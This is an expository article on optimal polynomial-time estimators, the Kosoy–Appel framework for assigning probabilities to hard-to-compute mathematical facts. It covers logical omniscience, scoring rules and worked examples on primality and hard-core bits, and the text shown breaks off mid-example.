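# Computationally bounded probability: optimal polynomial-time estimators for hard-to-compute facts

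## How a settled fact can be uncertain to a reasoner with little time

An optimal polynomial-time estimator is an efficient algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical facts that would take too much computation to work out exactly, and does so about as accurately as any efficient algorithm can. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy developed the idea in 2015 and 2016 and revised it with Alexander Appel in 2019. The theory belongs to computational complexity, the part of computer science that studies how much time and other resources problems take to solve. It also bears on an older puzzle in the philosophy of probability: whether anyone can sensibly be 20 per cent sure of an arithmetical statement that is already either true or false.

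*Optimal Polynomial-time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2020) introduces the puzzle with a number plate. Two friends are out walking when a car passes with the number 7614829, and one offers the other a bet on whether that number is prime. They could find out by dividing it by each of the about four hundred primes below its square root (a little under 2,760), but hardly anyone can do that in their head. Most people would still find some odds attractive and others not, and a little number theory is enough to estimate the probability that the number is prime.

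### Why the classical answer is 0 or 1

Ordinary probability theory does not allow such a figure. The seven digits on the plate determine whether the number is prime, so no other fact about the car, the street or the friend is relevant. The number is either prime in every possible state of affairs or composite in every one, so the probability that it is prime is either 1 or 0.

The usual betting argument for the laws of probability leads to the same conclusion. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and they call a set of beliefs coherent if no bookmaker can combine bets the believer considers fair into a sure loss for the believer. Suppose a reasoner gives the statement "7614829 is prime" a probability of 0.2, and will therefore buy or sell for 20 cents a ticket that pays one dollar if the number is prime. If the number is composite, the bookmaker sells the ticket and the reasoner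 loses 20 cents. If it is prime, the bookmaker buys the ticket and the reasoner loses 80 cents. Either loss is certain, because whether the number is prime is the same in every possible outcome. Any price strictly between zero and one dollar allows a sure loss in the same way, so the only coherent probabilities for the statement are 0 and 1.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a shorter argument for the result. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ" is also true, because a conditional with a true conclusion is true. By the laws of probability, a statement can't be more probable than anything it implies, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2.

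Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience. It requires anyone who believes certain things to believe everything that follows from them, however long the derivation. Garber, a philosopher of science, says people usually take it to follow from coherence. The demand also arises in the standard logic of knowledge, where an agent knows whatever holds in all the situations it cannot rule out. Logical truths hold in all of them, so the agent knows every logical truth. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways of repairing that logic, one of which defines knowledge by the algorithms an agent has for answering questions.

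How much the betting argument proves is open to dispute. The bookmaker can exploit the reasoner in the example just by having done the division, without knowing anything more about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that this makes the standard implausibly strong, since anyone who knows a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can take the reasoner's money. The classical answer, "0 or 1, whichever is right", is reasonable as a description of someone with unlimited time, but it doesn't help the person on the pavement, who doesn't know which is right.

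### Missing information and missing computation

The bet on the plate resembles a bet on a coin that has landed out of sight, but the two call for different remedies. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer that has an input wire, an output wire and a program we know. We may be unsure of the output because the input depended on a coin toss we did not see, or because we have not had time to work out what the program does. It might, for instance, compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. We could settle the question about the digit just by thinking longer, with no new observation of the world, but that would not help with the coin.

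Most real cases involve both missing information and missing computation. Missing information makes the right probability vary with the evidence, whereas missing computation makes it vary with the time available, even though the evidence stays the same. A person with ten seconds, a person with an hour and a person with a computer may reasonably reach three different degrees of confidence after looking at the same seven digits.

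One response, which goes back to the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967, is to relax the laws of probability so that a reasoner must obey them only once he has proved the relevant implication. He may then be uncertain about the plate. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this approach gives no guidance on how uncertain to be, and 5 per cent would be as acceptable as 95 per cent. A usable theory needs a standard for comparing estimates before anyone has the proof. By Kosoy's standard, an estimate is good if no other estimate made within the same time limits is noticeably closer to the truth on average.

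The words "on average" are essential because a time limit cannot make a single question hard. For any yes-or-no question, one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" gives the correct answer immediately, even if nobody knows which one. A time limit matters only when one program has to answer a whole family of questions, with too many answers to store.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues for the same shift on philosophical grounds, using an example from Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1600 − 9. The same people are stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the same fact answers both questions. It is hard to say whether they "know" that fact, but much easier to say, without contradiction, that they know a fast method for multiplying and lack one for factoring.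 Aaronson proposes to describe what people know by the infinite families of questions they can answer quickly. This does not settle every puzzle about logical omniscience (he calls his own answers only "semi-plausible"), but it provides a way to define lack of time.

### Origin of the theory

Kosoy first set out the theory in 2015, in a series of forum posts on what she then called optimal predictors. In those posts, a predictor is a family of Boolean circuits, with one fixed wiring of logic gates for each size of question. *Optimal predictor schemes* (2015) adds a parameter for the amount of computing resources and proves that a suitable predictor then exists for any class of yes-or-no questions with a probability distribution over them. Existence was a concern at the time. A reader of *A complexity theoretic approach to logical uncertainty draft*, an undated text on the same approach, worried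 that one of its central definitions might cover no problem of interest, and asked whether it was known to cover anything like calculating digits of π. The 2015 theorem applies to every problem, but it allows the error to vanish more slowly.

The paper appeared as a preprint in August 2016 under Kosoy's name, with "estimator" in place of "predictor". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate and where Garrabrant and his co-authors also worked, announced it that December in *New paper*. The announcement describes her framework as putting more weight on computational efficiency than theirs, and stresses that an estimator gives probabilities to a whole family of questions at once. It also mentions a use in the theory of idealised AI systems, where the mathematically correct answer is often infeasible to compute and an optimal estimator can supply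 a feasible substitute.

The paper's subtitle, *A Bayesian Notion of Approximation Algorithm*, refers to a gap in computer science. Approximation algorithms are usually designed for optimisation problems, where an answer can be close to the best one. For example, an algorithm can guarantee a delivery route at most 50% longer than the shortest. The answer to a yes-or-no question is either right or wrong. If algorithms instead answer such questions with a probability between 0 and 1, we can compare efficient algorithms by how close their answers are to the truth.

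Kosoy and Appel together revised the preprint into version 6, dated June 2019. The *Journal of Applied Logics* published the paper in 2020 (volume 7, issue 4, pages 561 to 675). Version 6 is the text to cite because earlier versions differ in content, and a theorem quoted from the 2016 preprint may not match its later form.

### What counts as efficient

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, when its number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial in the problem size n, such as n² or n³. The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers is efficient because it takes about n² steps. The fastest known way of factoring an n-digit number is not, because it takes about 2 to the power n^(1/3) steps by Aaronson's estimate, which outgrows every polynomial. The criterion is crude in extreme cases, and Aaronson concedes that an algorithm with 1.00000001ⁿ steps would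 in practice be far faster than one with n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But it hardly depends on the type of computer or on how the input is written, and an efficient algorithm that calls another efficient algorithm is still efficient. The theory of optimal estimators relies on this last property throughout, because its proofs repeatedly construct new estimators from old ones.

The number plate is an easy case by this criterion. Testing whether a number is prime takes only polynomial time, as Aaronson notes, even though nobody knows how to factor numbers that fast. A reasoner with the full polynomial allowance can therefore answer the friend's question with certainty, but the walker in the story has a much tighter limit. A question that stays uncertain even in polynomial time, as far as anyone knows, is whether the smaller of two large primes ends in a 3, given only their product.

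Besides time, Kosoy and Appel track two other resources. The first is random bits, which are coin tosses that an algorithm may use as it runs. For example, to estimate what share of assignments satisfy a logical formula with 200 variables, a program can try ten thousand assignments at random instead of all 2²⁰⁰, and its estimate will typically be off by half a percentage point or less.

The other resource is advice, a string of bits that is given to an algorithm and depends only on the size of the question. It resembles a printed table of logarithms, which others laboriously compiled and which then serves for every calculation of the kind. The theory limits how long the string may be but not how hard it is to produce, so the advice for size k could encode whether the k-th program on some list ever halts, which no single program can determine for every k. An advice string of polynomial length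 is far too short to hold the answers for all k-digit numbers, of which there are 9 × 10ᵏ⁻¹. But it can replace random bits by holding a sequence of coin tosses that works at least as well as the average one. Kosoy and Appel admit that algorithms with advice are not entirely realistic. They suggest reading them as programs that answer quickly after a slow preparation, but this reading fails when nothing can compute the advice. An algorithm that uses no advice is called uniform, meaning that one ordinary program handles questions of every size.

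Complexity theorists also distinguish the worst case from the average case. An algorithm that is efficient in the worst case runs quickly on every input of a given size. In average-case theory, they fix a probability distribution over the inputs and measure average performance. The two can differ greatly, as factoring shows. Half of all whole numbers are even, so an algorithm can often find a factor of a random number immediately, and the hard inputs are mostly special cases such as products of two large primes. Optimal estimators are judged by their average performance, so the quality of an estimate depends on how often each question comes up. A rule that does well on plates from passing traffic may do badly on plates that the friend has picked from a list of primes.

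A program can always store a finite number of answers in its own text, so requiring an estimator to be the best at every single size makes little sense. Kosoy and Appel require only that any shortfall become very small as the size grows. One common standard is that the shortfall be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial. The chance of guessing a random k-digit code on the first try is 10⁻ᵏ, which is negligible. The function 1/k¹⁰⁰ is tiny for all but the smallest k, but it shrinks too slowly to be negligible. The standard suits polynomial time because an efficient algorithm that repeats an attempt with a negligible chance of success still has only a negligible chance of ever succeeding.

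### Scoring an estimate

A scoring rule measures the accuracy of a probability estimate by assigning it a penalty once the truth is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes his expected penalty by reporting the probability he actually holds. Kosoy and Appel use the squared error, also known as the Brier score, which gives an estimate q a penalty of (q − 1)² if the statement is true and q² if it is false.

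Suppose that a fifth of the plates of some kind are prime and that the walker has no time to tell which. If he answers q every time, his average penalty is

0.2(1 − q)² + 0.8q² = (q − 0.2)² + 0.16.

The average penalty is smallest at q = 0.2, where it equals 0.16. Answering 0 every time would give a penalty of 0.2, and answering 1 every time would give 0.8. So although the truth about each plate is 0 or 1, his best answer in the time he has is 0.2.

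Penalizing the plain difference between estimate and truth would not have this effect. The average penalty would be 0.2(1 − q) + 0.8q = 0.2 + 0.6q, which is smallest at q = 0, so he would score best by claiming a certainty he does not have. Squared error also has a weakness. Its penalty for declaring a true statement impossible is only 1, so an estimator that is optimal on average can still output exactly 0 for a few true statements. A logarithmic score, which makes the penalty for such a mistake infinite, might prevent this. Kosoy and Appel mention this option but don't pursue it because it creates other difficulties.

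## The definition of an optimal polynomial-time estimator

Kosoy and Appel introduce their definition with a small model in which a reasoner has all the time he needs but not all the information. Someone draws an item x from a finite set according to a known probability distribution and tells the reasoner only m(x), some feature of x. From this he must estimate f(x), a number that x determines.

### A finite model

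Let x be a whole number from 1 to 12, with each number equally likely. Let m(x) be the parity of x, and let f(x) be 1 if x is prime and 0 if it is not. Four of the six odd numbers are prime (3, 5, 7 and 11), so a reasoner who knows only that x is odd should estimate f(x) as 2/3. Only one of the six even numbers is prime, so if he knows only that x is even, he should estimate 1/6. These estimates are the conditional expectations of f(x) given m(x), meaning the averages of f over the numbers with the same parity as x.

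Over the odd numbers, the answer 2/3 has an average squared error of 2/3 × (1/3)² + 1/3 × (2/3)² = 2/9. Over the even numbers, the answer 1/6 has an average squared error of 5/36. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall error is 13/72, or about 0.18. Five of the twelve numbers are prime, so a reasoner who does not hear the parity can do no better than answer 5/12 every time, which gives an error of 35/144, or about 0.24. The remainder of x on division by 6 is more informative than the parity. A reasoner who hears it can be certain about half of the numbers and has to answer 1/2 for the rest, which reduces the error to 1/8.

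No other function of the parity has an error as small as 13/72. If a share a of a group is prime, the average penalty for answering q in that group is (q − a)² + a(1 − a), which is smallest at q = a, as in the calculation for the number plates. So the pair of answers 2/3 and 1/6 is both the conditional expectation of f(x) given m(x) and the function of m(x) with the smallest average squared error. Kosoy and Appel use the second description because it doesn't mention conditional expectation.

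### From missing information to missing computation

Conditional expectation no longer helps once the reasoner sees x itself, because the average of f over all numbers equal to x is f(x), the classical answer of 0 or 1. The description by least error still applies, because it requires only a set of permitted estimates, and a time limit also defines such a set. Kosoy and Appel replace "functions of m(x)" with "functions that an algorithm can compute within the resource bound". The best estimate is the function in that set with the least squared error.

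In the finite model, we can find the best answer for the odd numbers without considering the even ones. With a time limit, we can treat groups of questions separately only if an efficient program can tell the groups apart. For example, an algorithm might be too confident about all numbers with some hidden property, and nobody could correct it without a fast test for that property.

The finite model also always has a best function, but there may be no best efficient algorithm. A program that takes n³ steps may be more accurate than every program that takes n², a program that takes n⁴ steps may be more accurate still, and so on without end. We therefore need a proof to know whether a given problem has an optimal estimator.

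### The questions and their answers

Kosoy and Appel call a class of questions a distributional estimation problem. It is a pair (D, f):

- D is a family of probability distributions on bit strings, with one distribution Dₖ for each value of a size parameter k.
- f is a bounded function that gives a real number, the true answer, for every string that has a positive probability under some Dₖ.

For example, Dₖ could be the distribution of the product of two random k-digit primes, and f(x) could be 1 if the smaller prime factor of x ends in a 3 and 0 otherwise. Because f takes only the values 0 and 1, this is a distributional decision problem, a standard concept in average-case complexity. We can read the estimates as probabilities. Kosoy and Appel also allow f to take other values. If x encodes a logical formula, f(x) could be the fraction of assignments that satisfy it, and an estimate is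 then an expected value.

The definition places few demands on the pair. It does not require that anyone can compute f, even with unlimited time, or that an efficient program can produce random questions from Dₖ. The parameter k is an index and need not equal the length of the string, but it is needed to set the time limit and determine what "in the long run" means.

### Limits on time, random bits and advice

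An efficient algorithm in this theory receives the size k, the question x, a string of random bits and an advice string. Its running time must be bounded by a polynomial in k, whatever the other inputs are. If Dₖ produces a question too long to read in that time, the algorithm has to answer after reading only part of it.

Kosoy and Appel leave the limits on random bits and advice adjustable, and describe each limit by a class of functions that they call a growth space. The class contains the permitted lengths as functions of k, and it has to meet four conditions:

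- It contains the function that is always 0.
- It contains the sum of any two of its members.
- It contains every function that is nowhere larger than one of its members.
- Each of its members stays below some polynomial.

The condition on sums allows one efficient algorithm to call another. The combined program needs the advice strings and coin tosses of both, so the lengths are added together.

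Four growth spaces cover most uses. If the class for advice contains only the zero function, the algorithms are uniform. If it contains the bounded functions, the advice can select one program from a fixed finite list at each size. Advice of logarithmic length can select from a list that grows polynomially with k. At k = 1,000, for instance, ten bits can identify one of about a thousand programs. Advice of polynomial length can hold a long sequence of coin tosses or a large table.

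The algorithm must also be able to compute efficiently, from k and the advice alone, how many random bits it uses. Otherwise the number of bits could itself serve as advice. For example, the number at size k could be even if the k-th program on some list halts and odd if it does not. A supposedly uniform algorithm could then count its random bits to decide which programs halt, which is an unsolvable problem.

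Kosoy and Appel note that allowing more advice gives a wider choice of candidates for the optimal estimator, but also improves the algorithms that the candidate has to match. An estimator that is optimal among uniform algorithms may be less accurate than an algorithm with advice. If the estimator can use advice too, it may be one that no ordinary program can reproduce. The most useful result is an estimator that needs little or no advice and is still as accurate as any algorithm with a lot of it.

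### The optimality inequality

Let P be an efficient algorithm whose outputs are rational numbers between fixed bounds. P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator for (D, f) if for every efficient algorithm Q there is an allowed error ε such that, for every size k,

E[(P(k, x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − f(x))²] + ε(k).

Here E is the average over questions x from Dₖ and over the coin tosses of the algorithm concerned. In words, no efficient algorithm's average squared error is smaller than P's by more than an allowed amount. P and Q have the same limits on random bits and advice, but each may have its own polynomial time bound.

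The average includes the coin tosses, so randomness in the output counts as error. Suppose P's output on a typical question varies from run to run, with average variance v. P's squared error is then v plus the squared error of its mean output. Let Q run P twice with fresh coin tosses and return the average of the two outputs. This halves the variance, so Q's error is v/2 smaller than P's. If P is optimal, v/2 must lie within the allowed error. An optimal estimator may therefore toss coins to reach its answer, for example to sample assignments of a formula, but the answer must be almost the same every time.

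Without ε, a Q that stores correct answers could beat any P that makes errors. Suppose P makes errors at size 50, and assume that only finitely many questions of that size can occur. Let Q look up the correct answers for size 50 in a table and otherwise do the same as P. The table may have more than 10⁵⁰ entries, but it does not grow with k, so Q still runs in polynomial time.

For this reason ε may depend on Q, and it can be large wherever Q has a stored table, so the definition gives no guarantee at size 50 or any other particular size. However, Kosoy and Appel show that a single ε is enough for a whole family of algorithms if they use finitely many programs and share the same limits on time, random bits and advice. When the limits permit some advice, the proof combines the family into one algorithm, whose advice at each size indicates the most accurate member. Since P has to match the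 combined algorithm, it also matches every member of the family.

### The allowed error

The class of functions that ε comes from is also adjustable. Kosoy and Appel call it a fall space and require its members to be bounded and non-negative. The class must contain the sum of any two members and every non-negative function that never exceeds a member. It must also contain the function 2 to the power −h(k) for some polynomial h.

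The condition on sums means that a proof can introduce a fixed number of small errors and their total will still be allowed. The last condition allows for rounding, since an efficient algorithm can write down only polynomially many digits. It also means that errors at finitely many sizes can be ignored, because 2^(−h(k)) is positive at every k and a large enough multiple of it exceeds them.

The negligible functions form such a class. So do the functions that stay below a constant times 1/(k + 1), which allow far more error. The set of all bounded functions also meets the conditions, even though it allows errors that don't vanish. With that class, every estimator with bounded output would be "optimal", so the strength of an optimality claim depends on the class of allowed errors.

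The class also affects how much accuracy is lost when theorems build on one another. Several of Kosoy and Appel's results enlarge the allowed error from ε to its square root. This makes no difference for negligible functions, whose square roots are also negligible, but it matters a good deal for the class based on 1/(k + 1), where an error of 0.0001 at k = 9,999 becomes 0.01.

### Optimal estimators and heuristic algorithms

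Average-case complexity already has a concept of an algorithm that is good enough on average. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) motivates it with NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient program can check a proof of a "yes". Many important problems are in NP, and unless every problem in NP has an efficient solution, no efficient algorithm solves the hardest of them exactly on all inputs. We may still hope for heuristic algorithms, which give the right answer on most inputs. In the version closest to Kosoy and Appel's definition, a heuristic algorithm answers yes or no in polynomial time and is wrong with negligible probability.

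We can restate this in terms of squared error. If an algorithm outputs only 0 and 1, its average squared error equals its probability of a wrong answer. Conversely, rounding an estimator's fractional outputs at 1/2 gives a yes-or-no algorithm. This algorithm is wrong only when the estimate was at least 1/2 away from the truth, which means a squared error of at least 1/4, so its probability of a wrong answer is at most four times the estimator's average squared error. A problem therefore has a heuristic algorithm of this kind exactly when some efficient estimator has a negligible average squared error.

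An optimal estimator can have a large squared error, as long as that error exceeds the error of any other efficient algorithm by at most a negligible amount. In the model with the numbers from 1 to 12, the best estimate from the parity has a squared error of 13/72 no matter how long the reasoner thinks. Every algorithm with negligible error is an optimal estimator, since squared error cannot be negative. The converse is false if one-way functions exist, because the constant 1/2 is then an optimal estimator for some problems, with a squared error of 1/4.

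A researcher can test a heuristic algorithm by counting its mistakes on questions with known answers. He cannot test optimality this way, because it is a claim about all efficient algorithms, including those that nobody has thought of. In the example with the product of two primes, the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 are about equally common, so the constant estimate 1/4 has an error of about 3/16. An efficient factoring method would reduce the error to 0, and a method that reliably gave even a slight hint about the last digit would reduce it a little. Showing that an estimator is optimal requires ruling out all such methods, and Kosoy and Appel expect this to make explicit constructions difficult in most cases.

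### A separate parameter for the computing budget

With a single parameter k and a negligible allowed error, some problems have no optimal estimator even though efficient algorithms nearly solve them. Suppose that for every exponent d some efficient algorithm solves a problem with an error of at most 1/kᵈ, but that no efficient algorithm has a negligible error. Any efficient P then has an error above 1/kᵈ for some d and infinitely many k. The algorithm for the exponent d + 1 has an error of at most 1/kᵈ⁺¹, which is smaller by a non-negligible amount, so P is not optimal. If the allowed error only had to tend to zero, each of these algorithms with d ≥ 1 would be optimal. *Quasi-optimal predictors*, one of Kosoy's early forum posts, introduces a weaker form of optimality and describes a problem that has a predictor of this kind but no optimal one.

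The two-parameter form, which goes back to *Optimal predictor schemes*, deals with this case differently. It has one parameter k for the size of the question and another, j, for the computing budget. The distribution of questions depends only on k. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time stays below a polynomial in k and j together. With an allowed error based on 1/(j + 1), P is optimal if for every efficient Q there is a constant M such that

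E[(P(k, j, x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, j, x) − f(x))²] + M/(j + 1)

for all k and j. Average-case complexity has a matching concept here as well. A heuristic scheme is an algorithm that accepts j as an extra input, runs in time polynomial in k and j, and is wrong with probability at most 1/(j + 1). If we set j = kᵈ, the scheme becomes an algorithm with an error of at most 1/kᵈ, and so a single scheme can supply the whole sequence of ever better algorithms described above. In the two-parameter form the scheme is itself an optimal estimator.

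The extra parameter also lets us follow the estimate for a fixed question as the budget grows. For the product of two random k-digit primes, consider a program that tries divisors for j steps, gives the exact answer if it finds a factor, and otherwise returns 1/4. Once j reaches 10ᵏ, the program has time to try every number up to the smaller prime, so its error is 0. An optimal estimator's error can exceed the program's by at most M/(j + 1), so at budgets of this size its estimates must be close to 0 or 1 on almost all questions. At small budgets, there may be no better estimate than 1/4.

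How fast the budget has to grow depends on the class of allowed errors. With M/(j + 1), the allowed error vanishes whenever j grows without limit, however slowly. Kosoy's 2015 proof that predictors exist for all problems used a weaker class. Kosoy told a reader of *Optimal predictor schemes* that no rate of budget growth with the size of the question guarantees that the error in that class tends to zero, and that only an average over a very long range of budgets has to vanish.

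### Why squared error

Squared error is one of many proper scoring rules. Kosoy and Appel justify choosing it by saying it is the only one that is proper for arbitrary expected values and not just for probabilities. Taken literally, this is incorrect. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (Banerjee, Guo and Wang, 2005) shows that the conditional expectation is the best prediction under every loss in a large family, the Bregman losses, and that, under mild conditions, no other losses have this property.

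To construct a Bregman loss, choose a convex function φ, that is, one whose graph curves upwards. The loss for an estimate q when the true value is t is

L(t, q) = φ(t) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(t − q),

where φ′(q) is the slope of φ at q. This is the height of the graph at t above the tangent line that touches it at q. With φ(t) = t² the formula gives (t − q)², the squared error. With φ(t) = t⁴ it gives t⁴ + 3q⁴ − 4q³t. Suppose that a quantity is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that its expected value is 1. The average of the fourth-power loss is then 8 + 3q⁴ − 4q³, which is smallest at q = 1, just as the average squared error is.

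Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, traces the characterisation to a 1971 article by the statistician Leonard Savage, and *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) still relies on it. Gneiting also reports two of Savage's results about squared error. Up to a constant factor, it is the only Bregman loss that depends only on the difference between the estimate and the truth, and the only one that stays the same when the two are swapped. Kosoy and Appel's claim becomes correct if we require either property of the loss.

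Whether the loss is a Bregman loss matters more than which Bregman loss it is. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared a forecaster who always gave the true conditional mean with a pessimist who always answered 0.05. The first forecaster did clearly better on squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist did slightly better on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), which is not a Bregman loss. Absolute error favours the median, which was small because most of the simulated values were small.

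For a reasoner with unlimited time, all Bregman losses with a strictly convex φ lead to the same estimate. With a time limit this is less obvious. The conditional expectation may be out of reach for every efficient algorithm, and two losses could rank the available algorithms differently. An identity from *A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss* (2020) helps to settle the question. For any two estimates P and Q of a true value f,

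L(f, Q) = L(f, P) + L(P, Q) − (f − P)(φ′(Q) − φ′(P)).

Let P be optimal for squared error, and average both sides over all questions. The last term measures how strongly P's errors correlate with φ′(Q) − φ′(P), which an efficient algorithm can calculate if φ′ is easy to compute. Kosoy and Appel prove that an optimal estimator's errors have almost no correlation with any bounded quantity that an efficient algorithm can calculate, provided that the algorithms may use a little advice and the allowed error may grow to its square root. Since the last term is then close to zero on average and L(P, Q) is never negative, P's average Bregman loss exceeds Q's by no more than an allowed error. Under these conditions, an estimator that is optimal for squared error is also optimal for every Bregman loss with a bounded and easily computed slope.

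The logarithmic loss does not meet these conditions. It is the Bregman loss for φ(q) = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q), whose slope, log(q/(1 − q)), is unbounded as q approaches 0 or 1. The difference matters most for estimates near 0 or 1. Kosoy and Appel's definition even permits estimates below 0 or above 1, but replacing such an estimate with the nearer endpoint preserves optimality, because it brings the estimate closer to the truth. For example, 1 is closer than 1.3 to the truth whether the truth is 0 or 1.

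Wrong estimates of exactly 0 or 1 cannot be cut off in this way, and they are one reason the logarithmic loss, which Kosoy and Appel leave aside, is awkward to use. If an algorithm has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of assigning probability 0 to a true statement, these mistakes add only a negligible 2⁻ᵏ to its average squared error but make its average logarithmic loss infinite.

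## Three worked examples: a number plate, a hard-core bit and a quadratic residue

An optimal estimator can be an exact algorithm, a constant or something in between. For primality it is exact, even though betting on whether a number plate is prime makes the answer look uncertain. For a hard-core bit in cryptography it is the constant 1/2. For quadratic residues, which are squares in modular arithmetic, it gives the exact answer in half of the cases and 1/2 in the rest.

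### The number plate

In Kosoy and Appel's story, the friend claims that 7614829 is composite and offers odds of 10 to 1. If the walker stakes a dollar on "prime", he wins ten dollars when he is right and loses his dollar when he is wrong. If his probability of being right is q, he gains 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1 dollars on average, so he should take the bet if q is above 1/11, or about 9%. The walker can learn nothing about the number from the offer itself, because his friend is no better at mental arithmetic and has probably never seen the car before.

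To estimate q, he starts from the prime number theorem, which implies that among the whole numbers near x, about one in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. "Near" here means in an interval that is short compared with x but long enough to contain many primes. Chance, a Dartmouth website on probability, states the result for any interval whose length grows without limit but more slowly than x. This claim is too broad, because an interval much shorter than ln x usually contains no primes.

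The natural logarithm of 7614829 is about 15.85, so roughly 6.3% of nearby numbers are prime. If the walker knew only the number's size, he should refuse the bet, since he would lose about 31 cents on average. But he can see that the number is odd. Half of all numbers are odd, and all the primes in this range are among them, so about 12.6% of nearby odd numbers are prime, which is enough to make the bet favourable.

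The last digit also shows that 5 is not a factor, and the digits add up to 37, so 3 is not a factor either. Two thirds of all numbers are not divisible by 3, so ruling out 3 multiplies the share of primes by 3/2. Ruling out 5 multiplies it by 5/4. Oddness had already doubled it, so the total multiplier is 15/4. A direct count agrees, since exactly 8 of any 30 consecutive numbers have none of the factors 2, 3 and 5. The probability is now 0.0631 × 15/4, or about 24%. Kosoy and Appel get 22% because they first round 1/ln 7614829 to 0.06. At 24%, the walker gains about $1.60 on average for each dollar he stakes.

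The tests also reduce the squared error. Suppose a rule answers 0 for every number with a factor among the tested primes and a fixed estimate q for the others. If p is the share of primes among nearby numbers, a share p/q of the numbers passes the tests, with an average squared error of q(1 − q). The rule's average squared error over all the numbers is therefore p(1 − q).

| Primes ruled out | Nearby numbers that pass | Estimate for these numbers | Average squared error |
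|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 6.3% | 0.059 |
| 2 | 50% | 12.6% | 0.055 |
| 2 and 3 | 33% | 18.9% | 0.051 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 27% | 23.7% | 0.048 |
| all below 271 | 10% | 63% | 0.023 |
| all up to the square root | 6.3% | 100% | 0 |

The figures for the primes below 271 come from a theorem of Franz Mertens. He proved that the product of p/(p − 1) over all primes p up to z is close to e^γ × ln z, where e^γ is a constant of about 1.78. With z = 271 the product is about 10, which raises the estimate from 6.3% to 63%. The same constant occurs in a conjecture about how common Mersenne primes (primes one less than a power of 2) are, and PrimePages' *Heuristics Model for the Distribution of Mersennes* gives a heuristic argument for this conjecture.

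We can't extend the formula to the square root of the number. It would give an 89% probability of being prime there, although a number with no prime factor up to its square root is certainly prime. The formula treats divisibility by different primes as independent, but a number of this size can have only a few large prime factors. For example, it cannot have three prime factors of 271 or more, because their product would be at least 19.9 million. The error is still small at z = 271.

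If a walker tried one prime after another, his estimate would rise to 63% over the first 57 divisions. The 58th, by 271, would reduce it to zero, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099. Kosoy and Appel report this in a footnote. The walker loses his dollar, but his estimate was sensible given the tests he had done.

People who search for large primes also use such estimates, usually to work out how long a search will take before they start it (Caldwell, 2021, *An Amazing Prime Heuristic*). In October 2000, two searchers found record pairs of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) on consecutive days. The primes in one pair had about 19,600 digits and those in the other about 20,000, and Caldwell says the similar sizes were no coincidence.

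### Why polynomial time settles the bet

Trial division, which the walker would have to use, is inefficient. It takes up to √n steps for a number n, and adding two digits to n makes √n ten times larger. Faster tests are based on Fermat's theorem that if p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves the remainder 1 when divided by p. We can compute this remainder quickly even for very large p. But some composite numbers also pass the test, and the Carmichael numbers pass it for every a that has no common factor with them. In the 1970s several mathematicians found improved tests that run in polynomial time, but these either used random bits or relied on an unproved hypothesis.

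*PRIMES is in P* (Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, 2004) gave the first efficient test that needs neither. It uses the fact that if a and n have no common factor, then n is prime exactly when the coefficients of (X + a)ⁿ and Xⁿ + a differ only by multiples of n. For example, (X + 1)³ = X³ + 3X² + 3X + 1, and the two middle coefficients are multiples of 3, so 3 is prime. In (X + 1)⁴ the coefficient of X² is 6, which is not a multiple of 4, so 4 is composite.

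Comparing all n coefficients would take even longer than trial division, so Agrawal and colleagues compare only the remainders of the two polynomials on division by Xʳ − 1, for a suitably small r. Some composite numbers may pass this weaker test for a few values of a. But Agrawal and colleagues prove that a number that passes for enough values, and has no factor up to r, is a prime or a power of a prime. Powers are easy to recognise. The number of steps grows roughly as the 7.5th power of the number of digits.

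An algorithm that runs this test and outputs 1 or 0 has a squared error of 0 at every size. It is therefore an optimal estimator for primality under any resource bound and any class of allowed errors. The walker's rule with three small primes is not optimal if the allowed error must be negligible. About 1/(2.3k) of the k-digit numbers are prime, so the error of his rule shrinks only in proportion to 1/k.

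If we allow errors up to a constant times 1/(k + 1), his rule becomes optimal. Answering 0 every time also becomes optimal, because it is wrong only for the primes and has an error of about 1/(2.3k). With this class of errors, we cannot use optimality to distinguish a perfect primality test from a program that declares every number composite.

For a question that stays uncertain in polynomial time, we need a problem that is hard on average.

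### A hard-core bit

Many cryptographic systems depend on one-way functions. A function f is one-way if an efficient algorithm can compute it but no efficient algorithm can invert it on average. To test an algorithm for inverting f, we choose a random string x of k bits, give the algorithm f(x), and check whether it returns a string that f maps to f(x). For a one-way function, every efficient algorithm succeeds with only negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that some problems in NP have no efficient solution.

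Kosoy and Appel use a one-way function f that is one-to-one, so no two strings have the same value. The question is f(x) and y, where x and y are random k-bit strings. The answer is the inner product of x and y modulo 2, written x·y. It is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. For x = 1011 and y = 0110, the only such position is the third, so x·y = 1.

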